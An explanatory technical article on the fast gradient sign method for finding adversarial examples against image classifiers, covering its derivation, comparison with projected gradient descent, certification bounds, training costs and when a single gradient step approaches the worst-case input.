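# The fast gradient sign method and why the worst-case input to a neural network is hard to find

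## What a worst-case input is and why it is searched for

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the system gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved each colour value up or down by 0.007, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

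An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. After GoogLeNet converts the image to its own scale, one level is about 0.007, so no value changed by more than about the smallest difference the file can record. The error came from choosing separately, for each value, whether to raise or lower it.

The worst-case input is the input within the permitted limit at which the network's error is largest. No known method finds it quickly for every network. The panda example came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a shortcut that estimates the worst-case input in one step.

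### The network, the loss and the gradient

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of every pixel in every colour) and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, which Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, write as f(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁾(… f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x))). A typical layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes each sum z through a ReLU, the unit max(0, z). A ReLU leaves positive z unchanged and returns 0 when z is negative, in which case it is off. The scores therefore follow straight-line pieces that meet at creases, one wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Without ReLUs or something like them, the whole chain would reduce to a single weighted sum.

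The loss measures how wrong the network is on an input whose right label is known. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label. With the published confidences, the loss on the panda photograph is 0.55. After the change, the network's confidence in "gibbon" leaves a probability of at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss is at least 4.96.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that one might change, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that quantity rises. Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights, adjusting the weights to lower the loss while the pictures stay fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the input to change the picture so that the loss rises. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes taking a picture of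 an airplane, finding the direction in the space of pictures that makes "cat" more probable, and pushing the picture a little that way. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes by starting at the loss and working back through the layers, multiplying the local slopes as it goes. One backward pass gives the slope for every pixel.

### The box around an input

The limit on the change needs a definition. The usual one in this literature is the max norm (ℓ∞), which measures a change by its largest single component. With a budget ε, each input value may move by at most ε in either direction, and the permitted inputs form a box around the original. The problem is then:

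maximise J(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where J is the loss, x the original input and y its right label. For pictures, x + δ must also stay within the legal range of pixel values.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify the max norm by the precision of the data. If a sensor or file format discards differences smaller than ε, a classifier should ignore them too, however many values change at once. This argument fits the panda well, but it fits other data less well. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, they set ε to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is too large to be a rounding error, and they defend it by pointing out that people can still read the digits. Whether an input counts as adversarial therefore depends on the budget, and a budget for one kind of data means little for another.

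Besides asking how high the loss can go, one can ask whether the box contains any input that the network gets wrong, and how far away the nearest such input is. Because a larger box contains every smaller one, the distance to the nearest adversarial example tells us whether the box contains one for any budget. Conversely, anyone who can answer the yes-or-no question for any budget can approximate the distance by repeatedly halving the range of budgets. When there are many labels, the highest loss doesn't always show whether the network errs, because the loss can be high even when the network's answer is right, if the wrong labels share the remaining probability. Work that aims at proofs therefore often uses margins, each of which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. The network errs when some margin is above zero.

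Suppose a made-up network has two inputs, two labels and two ReLUs, A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Let the margin of the wrong label be g = 2A + 2B − 0.6. At the input x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.45, A is 0.05, B is 0 and g is −0.5, so the network classifies it correctly. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can rise to 0.60 and x₂ can fall to 0.35. This raises g to −0.1, the highest value in the box, so the box contains no adversarial example. The nearest one lies just beyond ε = 0.125, where x₁ − x₂ can reach 0.3 and g can reach 0.

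A search can get stuck even in this network. If it starts at a point where x₂ is the larger input and follows the slope uphill, it ends at (0.40, 0.55), where g is only −0.3 and every small move either lowers g or takes the input out of the box. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, meaning that a search can reach a local peak with no sign that a higher one exists. Large networks have far more creases than this one, and OpenAI says that good theoretical tools for describing the solutions of such problems are lacking.

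### Bounds from attacks and bounds from certificates

For ReLU networks the yes-or-no question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No fast method can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Nobody has settled whether P = NP. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but such a proof would not automatically yield P ≠ NP (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, so many individual networks and inputs may still be easy.

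Since the exact answer can be too hard to compute, researchers bound it from above and below. An attack is any procedure that proposes inputs inside the box. The worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss an attack reaches, so an attack gives a lower bound. Other methods can calculate an upper bound, which the loss or the margin cannot exceed anywhere in the box. If the upper bound on every wrong label's margin is below zero, this is a certificate, a proof that no input within the budget fools the network. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) contrasts the two kinds of bound in this way and gives FGSM as an example of an attack whose loss is used in place of the true worst case.

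A successful attack therefore proves that the network has a weakness, and anyone can check the adversarial example by running the network once. A failed attack does not prove that the network has no weakness. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) makes the same point about distance, where the direction of the bounds is reversed. An adversarial example found at some distance shows that the nearest one is no farther away, but failing to find one within a given distance does not guarantee that none exists there.

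An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, as a thought experiment from OpenAI shows. A classifier that returns probabilities is changed to return only the most likely label. A tiny change to the picture now usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier still gets wrong every picture it got wrong before. This is usually called gradient masking, because the gradients mislead the attack while the adversarial examples remain.

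Certification methods fail by being too cautious. In the two-input network, the easiest way to get an upper bound on g is to bound each ReLU separately. With ε = 0.1, A can reach 0.25 and B can reach 0.15, so g cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2. Because this bound is above zero, it doesn't certify the network, even though the network is safe. The bound is too high because it adds the maximum contributions of A and B, which are never on at the same time. With ε = 0.05, the same calculation gives −0.2, which certifies the network. This method can certify budgets up to 0.075, while the true limit is 0.125.

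Practical methods are loose in the same way, on a larger scale. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant L, which means that a change of size ε in the input changes the output by at most Lε. The method then assumes the most harmful output change of that size. This is quick to compute but pessimistic, because there may be no permitted input that produces that output change.

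Both kinds of bound also apply to a whole test set. Adversarial error is the share of test inputs for which an adversarial example exists within the budget. The share that an attack fools is a lower bound on this error, and the share without a certificate is an upper bound. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) therefore treats the uncertified share as a provable limit on what any attack could achieve. Some inputs are classified correctly but are neither successfully attacked nor certified. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls their share the certification gap. When an evaluation reports only an attack's success rate, the size of this gap is unknown, and a low rate may reflect a strong network or a weak attack.

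### The first searches, and the need for a faster one

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the distance question of finding the smallest change to a picture that makes the network return a chosen wrong label. They measured the change by its Euclidean length rather than by the max norm. They called the exact computation a hard problem and replaced it with an easier one, minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label. They tried several values of the weight, c, to find the one that gives the closest adversarial example. For each value they ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that takes many steps and uses the gradients of recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. This procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, but it is an approximation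 for neural networks.

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found adversarial examples very close to the original input for every sample and every network they studied. A search is needed because random noise is a poor way to find these examples, even though they are close by. On one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of those images.

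The same paper contains an early form of the certificate. For each layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, it gives an upper bound on how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. Small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial example exists nearby. A product this large gives no useful guarantee, but the paper points out that it does not show the network is fragile either.

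People search for worst-case inputs to test finished networks and to train new ones. A slow search is tolerable in testing, because a tester can take a few hundred inputs and wait. In adversarial training, the training program feeds the network inputs that an attack has made as harmful as it can. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version with a small network on MNIST, mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. The error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with dropout (both are standard guards against overfitting). These figures do not measure resistance to attack.

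Training on adversarial examples requires repeated searches because the weights keep changing, and an example made for earlier weights may no longer fool the network. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so making a new example for each image in a single pass through the data takes 60,000 runs of the search. Each run takes many optimiser steps for several values of c, and training takes many passes. Goodfellow and colleagues write that this amount of computation had made the approach impractical.

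A faster attack avoids the heavy computation, but *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* raises a problem that applies to all training of this kind. Training lowers the loss that the attack reached, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. Where the attack does badly, the network looks better than it is, and the optimiser may move towards those places. How much this matters depends on how close a fast attack comes to the true worst case. FGSM is about as fast as an attack can be, because it replaces the whole L-BFGS search with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.

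## How the fast gradient sign method works and what it costs

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the FGSM step by replacing the loss with a linear approximation and maximising that instead. The true loss may have many peaks over the box, but the approximation peaks only at the edge, and simple algebra finds its highest point.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, measured at the original input x. The first-order Taylor expansion estimates the loss at a nearby input by assuming that the slopes in g stay the same all the way there:

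J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ appears in just one term of the sum, and its limit does not depend on what happens to the other inputs. The attacker can therefore settle the n changes one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. In both cases the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Putting the choices together gives

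δ = ε sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

‖g‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Where a slope is exactly zero, every choice of δᵢ gives the same result. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) uses the usual convention that sign(0) = 0, which leaves that input unchanged.

The sizes of the slopes affect the predicted gain but not the step. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 moves just as far as a pixel with a slope of 10, because once one pixel has moved by ε, moving another by ε doesn't increase the max norm.

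An attacker who maximises the estimate may fall short of the true maximum loss by an amount that depends on how fast the slopes change inside the box. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) contains a proof that the loss after the sign step differs from the true maximum by a term of order ε². Halving a small budget therefore cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter but only halves the gain. The proof assumes that the slopes change smoothly, but in a ReLU network they jump at every crease.

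### Other limits, chosen labels and valid pixel values

The step uses the sign of the gradient because the limit on the change is a box, and a different limit gives a different step. Suppose the attacker must keep the Euclidean length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, within ε. The sum g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the change. It is largest when the change points along the gradient and has length ε, so the best step is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂. Pixels with steep slopes now move further than the others, because the limit applies to the combined change across all pixels.

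*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves the general rule that the predicted gain is ε times the "dual norm" of the gradient. The ℓ1 norm is dual to the max norm, and the Euclidean norm is dual to itself. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the dual norm is the largest single slope, so the attacker does best by changing only the steepest pixel. For a gradient of (3, 4), the predicted gain is 7ε under the max norm, 5ε under the Euclidean norm and 4ε under the ℓ1 norm.

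The same ε permits changes of very different sizes, so those gains do not mean that one attack is stronger than another. A full sign step on n inputs has Euclidean length √n·ε. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) gives this length as 28ε for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. With the ε of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the length is 7 before any adjustment for valid pixel values. Johnson and Rim put the length of an MNIST image itself at about 9.2.

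An attacker may also want one particular wrong label, t. The loss then measures how far the network is from answering t, and the attacker lowers it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, set the two forms side by side:

- untargeted: x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))
- targeted: x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the input. With two labels and the usual log loss, the two forms give the same step, because moving away from one label means moving towards the other. With more than two labels, they usually differ.

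The step can also push a pixel below black or above white. This is usually fixed by clipping, which replaces any value outside the valid range with the nearest valid one. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes clipping as an option in cleverhans, a software library of standard attacks. The derivation still holds after clipping, because each pixel's permitted values still form an interval, only a shorter one, and the clipped step still goes to the end that the slope favours. It no longer holds under a Euclidean limit, because the pixels share a limit on their total change, and clipping one pixel leaves part of that change unused.

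### A worked example

In this invented example, a linear classifier computes the score s = w·x with weights w = (0.5, −1, 2, −0.25) and answers "yes" when s is positive. The input is x = (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4), the right answer is "yes", and each input value must lie between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the classifier correctly answers "yes".

The loss rises as the score falls, so the loss gradient points in the direction of −w and its sign is (−1, +1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.2, the FGSM step changes the input as follows.

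| Input | Weight | Original value | After the step | After clipping | Change in score, before clipping | Change in score, after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| x₄ | −0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | | | −0.75 | −0.55 |

The score falls from 0.4 to −0.35, or to −0.15 with clipping, and the classifier outputs "no" in both cases. The change without clipping is −ε‖w‖₁ = −0.75, since the absolute weights add up to 3.75. A step along w itself, scaled to fit in the same box, would lower the score by only about 0.53 before clipping, because it would move x₃ by the full 0.2 and the others by less.

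Random noise of the same size is even weaker. If each input moves up or down by 0.2 on a coin toss, the changes in the score average zero. Of the 16 possible outcomes, half raise the score, four lower it enough to change the answer, and only one reaches −0.35. Goodfellow and colleagues also observe that noise in general has no average effect along any fixed direction and often makes the input easier to classify.

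### Why many small changes add up

Choosing the signs by coin toss has a one-in-four chance of changing the answer only because there are just four inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear score with n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. The sign step changes the score by ε·m·n, since each input contributes εm on average and all the contributions have the same sign. The max norm of the change is still ε however large n is. With enough inputs, the score can therefore shift a long way without any single input value changing noticeably.

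Under random noise the contributions mostly cancel, so their total is typically about ε‖w‖₂, which is εm√n when all the weights have the same size. The sign step then changes the total √n times as much as noise does. This factor is 2 for four inputs, 28 for an MNIST image, and about 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

This argument assumes that m does not fall as n rises. If a picture's resolution is doubled and each weight becomes smaller after training, the total may grow more slowly or not at all. The formula also leaves out the score on the original input, which the attacker has to overcome. A shift of 10 is harmless if that score is 50. A linear classifier is fragile when ε‖w‖₁ is large compared with its usual scores, and high dimension makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

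### Linear classifiers, where the step is exact

For a linear score, the Taylor expansion is exact, so the sign step changes the score as much as the box allows. MIT's *lecture 11* uses this case to show that adversarial examples are not unique to deep networks.

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, it gives label +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+b)), where b is a constant that training sets along with the weights. Its loss is

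J = ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ).

The function ζ is curved, so the straight-line estimate of the loss is no longer exact. In the worked example, with b = 0, the loss is 0.51 at the original input. After the unclipped step, the estimated loss is 0.81 and the true loss is 0.88. But ζ always rises with its argument, so any input that maximizes −y(w·x + b) also maximizes the loss. Because that quantity is linear in x, FGSM finds the true worst-case input for logistic regression at every budget.

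Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary MNIST images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. Because the method is exact here, no other attack within the box could do better against this model. The gradient at every image is a multiple of w, so the attack adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. They note that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

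Exactness also removes the search from training. Since the worst-case change always lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, the worst-case loss has a formula:

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Training can minimise this directly, without constructing any adversarial examples. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* calls the substitution Optimal Adversarial Training and uses it for linear models. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y multiplying the whole bracket. That is right for y = +1, but for y = −1 it would make the attack lower the loss.)

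The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, an older technique that keeps the weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but here the term is inside ζ. If ε‖w‖₁ is 0.75 and the classifier gets an image right with y(w·x + b) = 10, the attack raises the loss on that image from about 0.00005 to about 0.0001, so the term has almost no influence on training. Weight decay with the same coefficient would add the full 0.75 whatever the margin. On images that the classifier gets wrong, the term inside ζ adds nearly its full value to the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it can make a model that already fits badly fit worse.

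With three or more labels, a single sign step may not find the worst input even for a linear model, because the log loss combines several scores and one change to the input usually cannot be the worst for all of them at once. The margin of each wrong label is still linear, so an attacker can take a separate sign step for each wrong label, using the slope of its margin. If the box contains any adversarial example, at least one of these steps will find one. With ten labels, this takes nine steps. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is therefore easy for a linear classifier, so the hardness of the general problem has to come from the ReLUs.

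For deep networks there is no such formula, but the first-order estimate gives an approximate one, J(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* accordingly interprets FGSM training as a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. It calls the penalty unnatural because its size depends on the gradient's direction, even when the gradient's length is fixed.

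### Projected gradient descent

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original input, and then trusts them across the whole box. The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and measure again after each one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which describes FGSM as designed to be "fast, rather than optimal", credits this refinement to Kurakin and colleagues, whose version is known as the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from random points in the box, and projected gradient descent (PGD) now usually refers to this form:

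```
best ← x
repeat r times:                          (restarts)
    δ ← random point with every δᵢ between −ε and ε
    repeat k times:                      (steps)
        g ← gradient of J(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip every δᵢ to the range −ε to ε
        clip x + δ to the valid range and adjust δ to match
    if J(x + δ, y) > J(best, y):
        best ← x + δ
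return best
```

The "projection" in the name is the return to the nearest permitted point after a step leaves the box, which is done by clipping. The gradient must be computed at the current point, x + δ. Mądry and colleagues print the update with the gradient at x, which would repeat the same step k times, but the pseudocode in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) correctly uses x + δ. With one step of size α = ε, no restarts and a start at δ = 0, the procedure is FGSM.

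Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient at each step because it makes the step size easier to choose. Every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by exactly α, however steep the slope. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of 2 colour levels with ε = 8 levels, and 20 steps for a harder test. For the version that starts at the original input, Xu and colleagues suggest ε/α + 10 steps, so that a pixel can reach the edge of its range with steps to spare.

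Restarts help because a search can end at a local peak that isn't the highest. In the two-input network from the previous section, with ε = 0.1, a search with small steps ends at the lower of the two peaks whenever it starts at a point where x₂ is larger than x₁. Such points make up about 28% of the box, so a single random start misses the worst case about 28% of the time, and three random starts all miss it about 2% of the time. FGSM starts from the original input and goes directly to the higher peak.

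So PGD does not always do better than FGSM, and on a linear model it can at best match it. With the MNIST settings of Mądry and colleagues, a pixel can move at most 0.4 in 40 steps, so one that starts near the wrong end of its 0.6-wide range can't reach the other end. If the slopes never change sign and clipping to valid values has no effect, PGD achieves on average about 89% of the change in score that FGSM achieves in one step. An attacker can guarantee a result at least as good as FGSM's by adding the FGSM result to the list of candidates, which takes almost no extra computation.

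A one-step attack with a random start, which Wong and colleagues use for training, falls between the two methods. It picks a random point in the box, takes one sign step and clips the result to the box. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that the random start makes the change shorter on average than the √n·ε of a plain FGSM step, and argues that the straight-line estimate is more accurate over the shorter distance. On a linear model, the shorter change also reduces the attack's gain, to an average of 75% of the FGSM gain with a step size of ε and 86% with 1.25ε, which Wong and colleagues found to work better in training.

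### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs the network on an input, and a backward pass uses the results to compute gradients by backpropagation. FGSM uses one forward pass and one backward pass. PGD with k steps uses k of each, and r restarts bring the total to rk of each. Checking whether the network misclassifies each finished candidate takes one more forward pass per candidate.

In adversarial training, updating the weights after the attack takes another forward and backward pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore counts T + 1 pairs of passes for each batch of training images when the attack takes T steps, compared with one pair in ordinary training. For the same reason, Wong and colleagues count FGSM training as twice the work of ordinary training. They also describe PGD training with N steps as typically N times slower. That figure omits the pair for the weight update,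 which makes little difference at 40 steps but matters at one or two.

A backward pass takes less compute in an attack than in training. At each layer, backpropagation can compute slopes with respect to the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer below, and slopes with respect to the layer's weights. Training needs both, while an attack needs only the slopes with respect to the inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes in training, but only about as much as one in an attack. Including the initial forward pass, an ordinary training update takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and a PGD step about as much as two.

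The table applies both ways of counting. It leaves out the forward passes that check the candidates.

| Method | Pairs for an attack | Attack cost in forward passes | Pairs for a training update | Update cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| PGD, k steps | k | 2k | k + 1 | 2k + 3 |
| PGD, k steps, r restarts | rk | 2rk | rk + 1 | 2rk + 3 |

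By the finer count, FGSM training takes about 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. The factor is about 5.7 with 7 PGD steps and about 28 with 40. The loss function can add to this. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* gives about 27 forward passes for an update with 10 PGD steps, compared with 23 in the table, because its TRADES training loss needs extra passes.

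The difference is much larger in testing. The strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on their MNIST network took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. That requires 2,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, or 20 million for the 10,000 test images, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. The restarts can run in parallel on suitable hardware, but the steps within a run can't, since each begins where the last one ended. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarts in training, where the program already returns to every image many times and picks a new random start each time.

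These counts assume that training treats the change δ as a constant when updating the weights, although changing the weights would also change the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the slope of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for this effect. For logistic regression, ignoring the effect still gives the correct slopes of the exact worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues appeal to a more general result, Danskin's theorem, under which the slopes at the true worst-case input give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, because the slope is undefined at some points and the attacks find only approximate maxima.

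Some training methods reduce the number of backward passes further. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) stops the PGD search early, so many images need fewer than k backward passes. The number rises during training because the search takes longer to find inputs that the network gets wrong. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) computes the slopes for the weights and the image in the same backward pass. FGSM training can't do this directly, because it needs the image's slopes at the original input and the weights' slopes at the changed one. The "free" method trains on the same batch m times in a row and uses the image's slopes from each round to change the image for the next. It makes m times fewer passes through the data, so the total number of backward passes stays close to that of ordinary training.

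Pass counts give only a rough estimate of running time. When Johnson and Rim timed PGD training on MNIST, the time grew linearly with the number of steps. Each step added about half the time of ordinary training, somewhat less than the two-thirds in the table. Even by the less favourable count, making a new FGSM example for every training image takes only as many pairs of passes as one ordinary training epoch, far fewer than the L-BFGS search needed.

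## When one gradient step comes close to the worst case

FGSM finds the corner of the box where a linear estimate of the loss is highest. It can miss the true worst case if the estimate is too high at that corner or too low elsewhere in the box. A limit on these errors therefore limits how far the loss at that corner can fall below the worst case.

### A bound on the shortfall

Let γ be the largest error of the estimate anywhere in the box, in either direction. The estimate reaches its maximum, J(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁, at the FGSM corner. The true loss is at most γ above this maximum anywhere in the box, and at most γ below it at the FGSM corner. FGSM therefore falls short of the true maximum loss by at most 2γ.

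If the slopes change smoothly, γ has a simple limit. Suppose that moving the input by a max-norm distance r changes the gradient by at most βr, where the change in the gradient is the sum of the absolute changes in all the slopes (its ℓ1 norm). Now move in a straight line from x to x + δ. After a fraction t of the way, no input value has moved by more than tε, so the slopes have changed by at most βtε in total. Each input value travels at most ε over the whole path, so the changed slopes can add or remove loss at a rate of at most βtε² per unit of t. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives γ ≤ βε²/2, and therefore

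true maximum − loss after the FGSM step ≤ βε².

This bound gives the constant for the ε² rule in the previous section, and no smaller constant works for every loss. An invented one-dimensional loss, aδ − ½βδ|δ| with a small and positive, shows why. Its slope at the start is a, so FGSM moves to δ = ε, where the loss is aε − ½βε². At δ = −ε the loss is ½βε² − aε, which is higher by βε² − 2aε. This gap approaches βε² as a shrinks. One step is least reliable where the loss is almost flat, as it is at the start of this example. Since the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₁, the bound is useful only when βε is much smaller than ‖g‖₁.

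The bound can also overstate the shortfall. For the logistic loss, β is at most ‖w‖₁²/4. In the worked example of the previous section, ε‖w‖₁ was 0.75, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.070. At the FGSM corner it is wrong by 0.069. The bound therefore allows a shortfall of 0.14, but the true shortfall is zero because FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression.

### Creases in ReLU networks

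In a ReLU network the slopes jump at each crease, so no finite β covers a box with a crease near its centre. How close one gradient step comes to the worst case depends instead on which ReLUs are unstable, meaning they are on for some inputs in the box and off for others.

If no ReLU is unstable, each one either passes its input unchanged throughout the box or returns 0 throughout the box. Every layer is then a fixed weighted sum, and so is the whole network. FGSM applied to a score, or to the margin between two scores, therefore finds the exact maximum. For the log loss, the previous section's results for linear classifiers apply.

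Stability is easy to check in the first layer. A ReLU's input z = w·x + b can move by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the ReLU is stable if |z| is larger than that. Checking a deeper layer first requires a bound on the range of the values that reach it. In the two-input network from the first section, |z| is 0.05 and ‖w‖₁ is 2 for both ReLUs, so both are stable for any ε below 0.025. Both are unstable at ε = 0.1, yet FGSM still finds the highest margin, so stability is sufficient but not necessary for FGSM to succeed.

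For a network with one hidden layer, a short calculation limits the harm that unstable ReLUs can do. Let the score be a weighted sum of the inputs plus terms of the form aⱼ·max(0, zⱼ), and let wⱼ be the weights inside zⱼ. The value zⱼ can pass its crease by at most rⱼ = max(0, ε‖wⱼ‖₁ − |zⱼ|). Because a ReLU only bends upwards, its true value lies between 0 and rⱼ above its straight-line estimate. It follows that

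shortfall of FGSM on the score ≤ |a₁|r₁ + |a₂|r₂ + …

A ReLU with a negative aⱼ can make the score at the FGSM corner lower than the estimate, and one with a positive aⱼ can create a higher point elsewhere. A few ReLUs that barely cross their creases add little to the bound, but many that cross by a wide margin make it too large to be useful.

### Two failures in one dimension

The two losses below are made-up functions of a single number δ, which can range from −1 to 1. Each has one point where its slope changes abruptly. The search starts at δ = 0.

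| | δ − 3·ReLU(δ − 0.5) | 0.2δ + 2·ReLU(−δ − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 1 | 0.2 |
| Where FGSM lands | δ = 1 | δ = 1 |
| Loss there | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Where the true maximum is | δ = 0.5 | δ = −1 |
| Loss there | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Shortfall | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bound on the shortfall from \|a\|r | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With the first loss, FGSM moves in the right direction but overshoots. The slope changes from +1 to −2 halfway through the step, so the full step ends with a loss below the starting value of 0. Smaller steps avoid this. A search with steps of 0.01 climbs to 0.5 and then moves back and forth between 0.50 and 0.51, where the loss is at least 0.48. An attacker could also keep the FGSM direction and try several step lengths, which takes only forward passes.

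With the second loss, FGSM steps in the wrong direction. The loss rises gently to the right of the start, but the higher peak is at the far left, beyond a dip at δ = −0.5. A search with small steps from 0 reaches the same point as FGSM, however many steps it takes. It finds the higher peak only if it starts to the left of the dip, which a random start does one time in four. Ten random starts all miss it about 6% of the time.

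Restarts become much less effective as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the loss is the sum of ten copies of the second function, each with its own δᵢ. The true maximum is 8.0 and FGSM reaches 2.0. A search from a single random start reaches 3.5 on average. It finds the maximum only if all ten values start on the correct side, which has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The best of 20 random starts most often has five of the ten values right, for a loss of 5.0.

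This problem is still easy for anyone who knows how the loss is built. Each δᵢ affects only its own term, so ten one-dimensional searches solve it. In a deep network, later layers combine the inputs, so the best choice for one value can depend on the choices for the others. The exact problem would not be NP-hard without these interactions.

### The claim that deep networks are nearly linear

Whether one step suffices in practice depends on how close to linear real networks are inside the box. In the paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are nearly linear there, and that this is the main cause of adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that engineers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and tune even networks with S-shaped units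 to stay mostly on the straight part of the curve.

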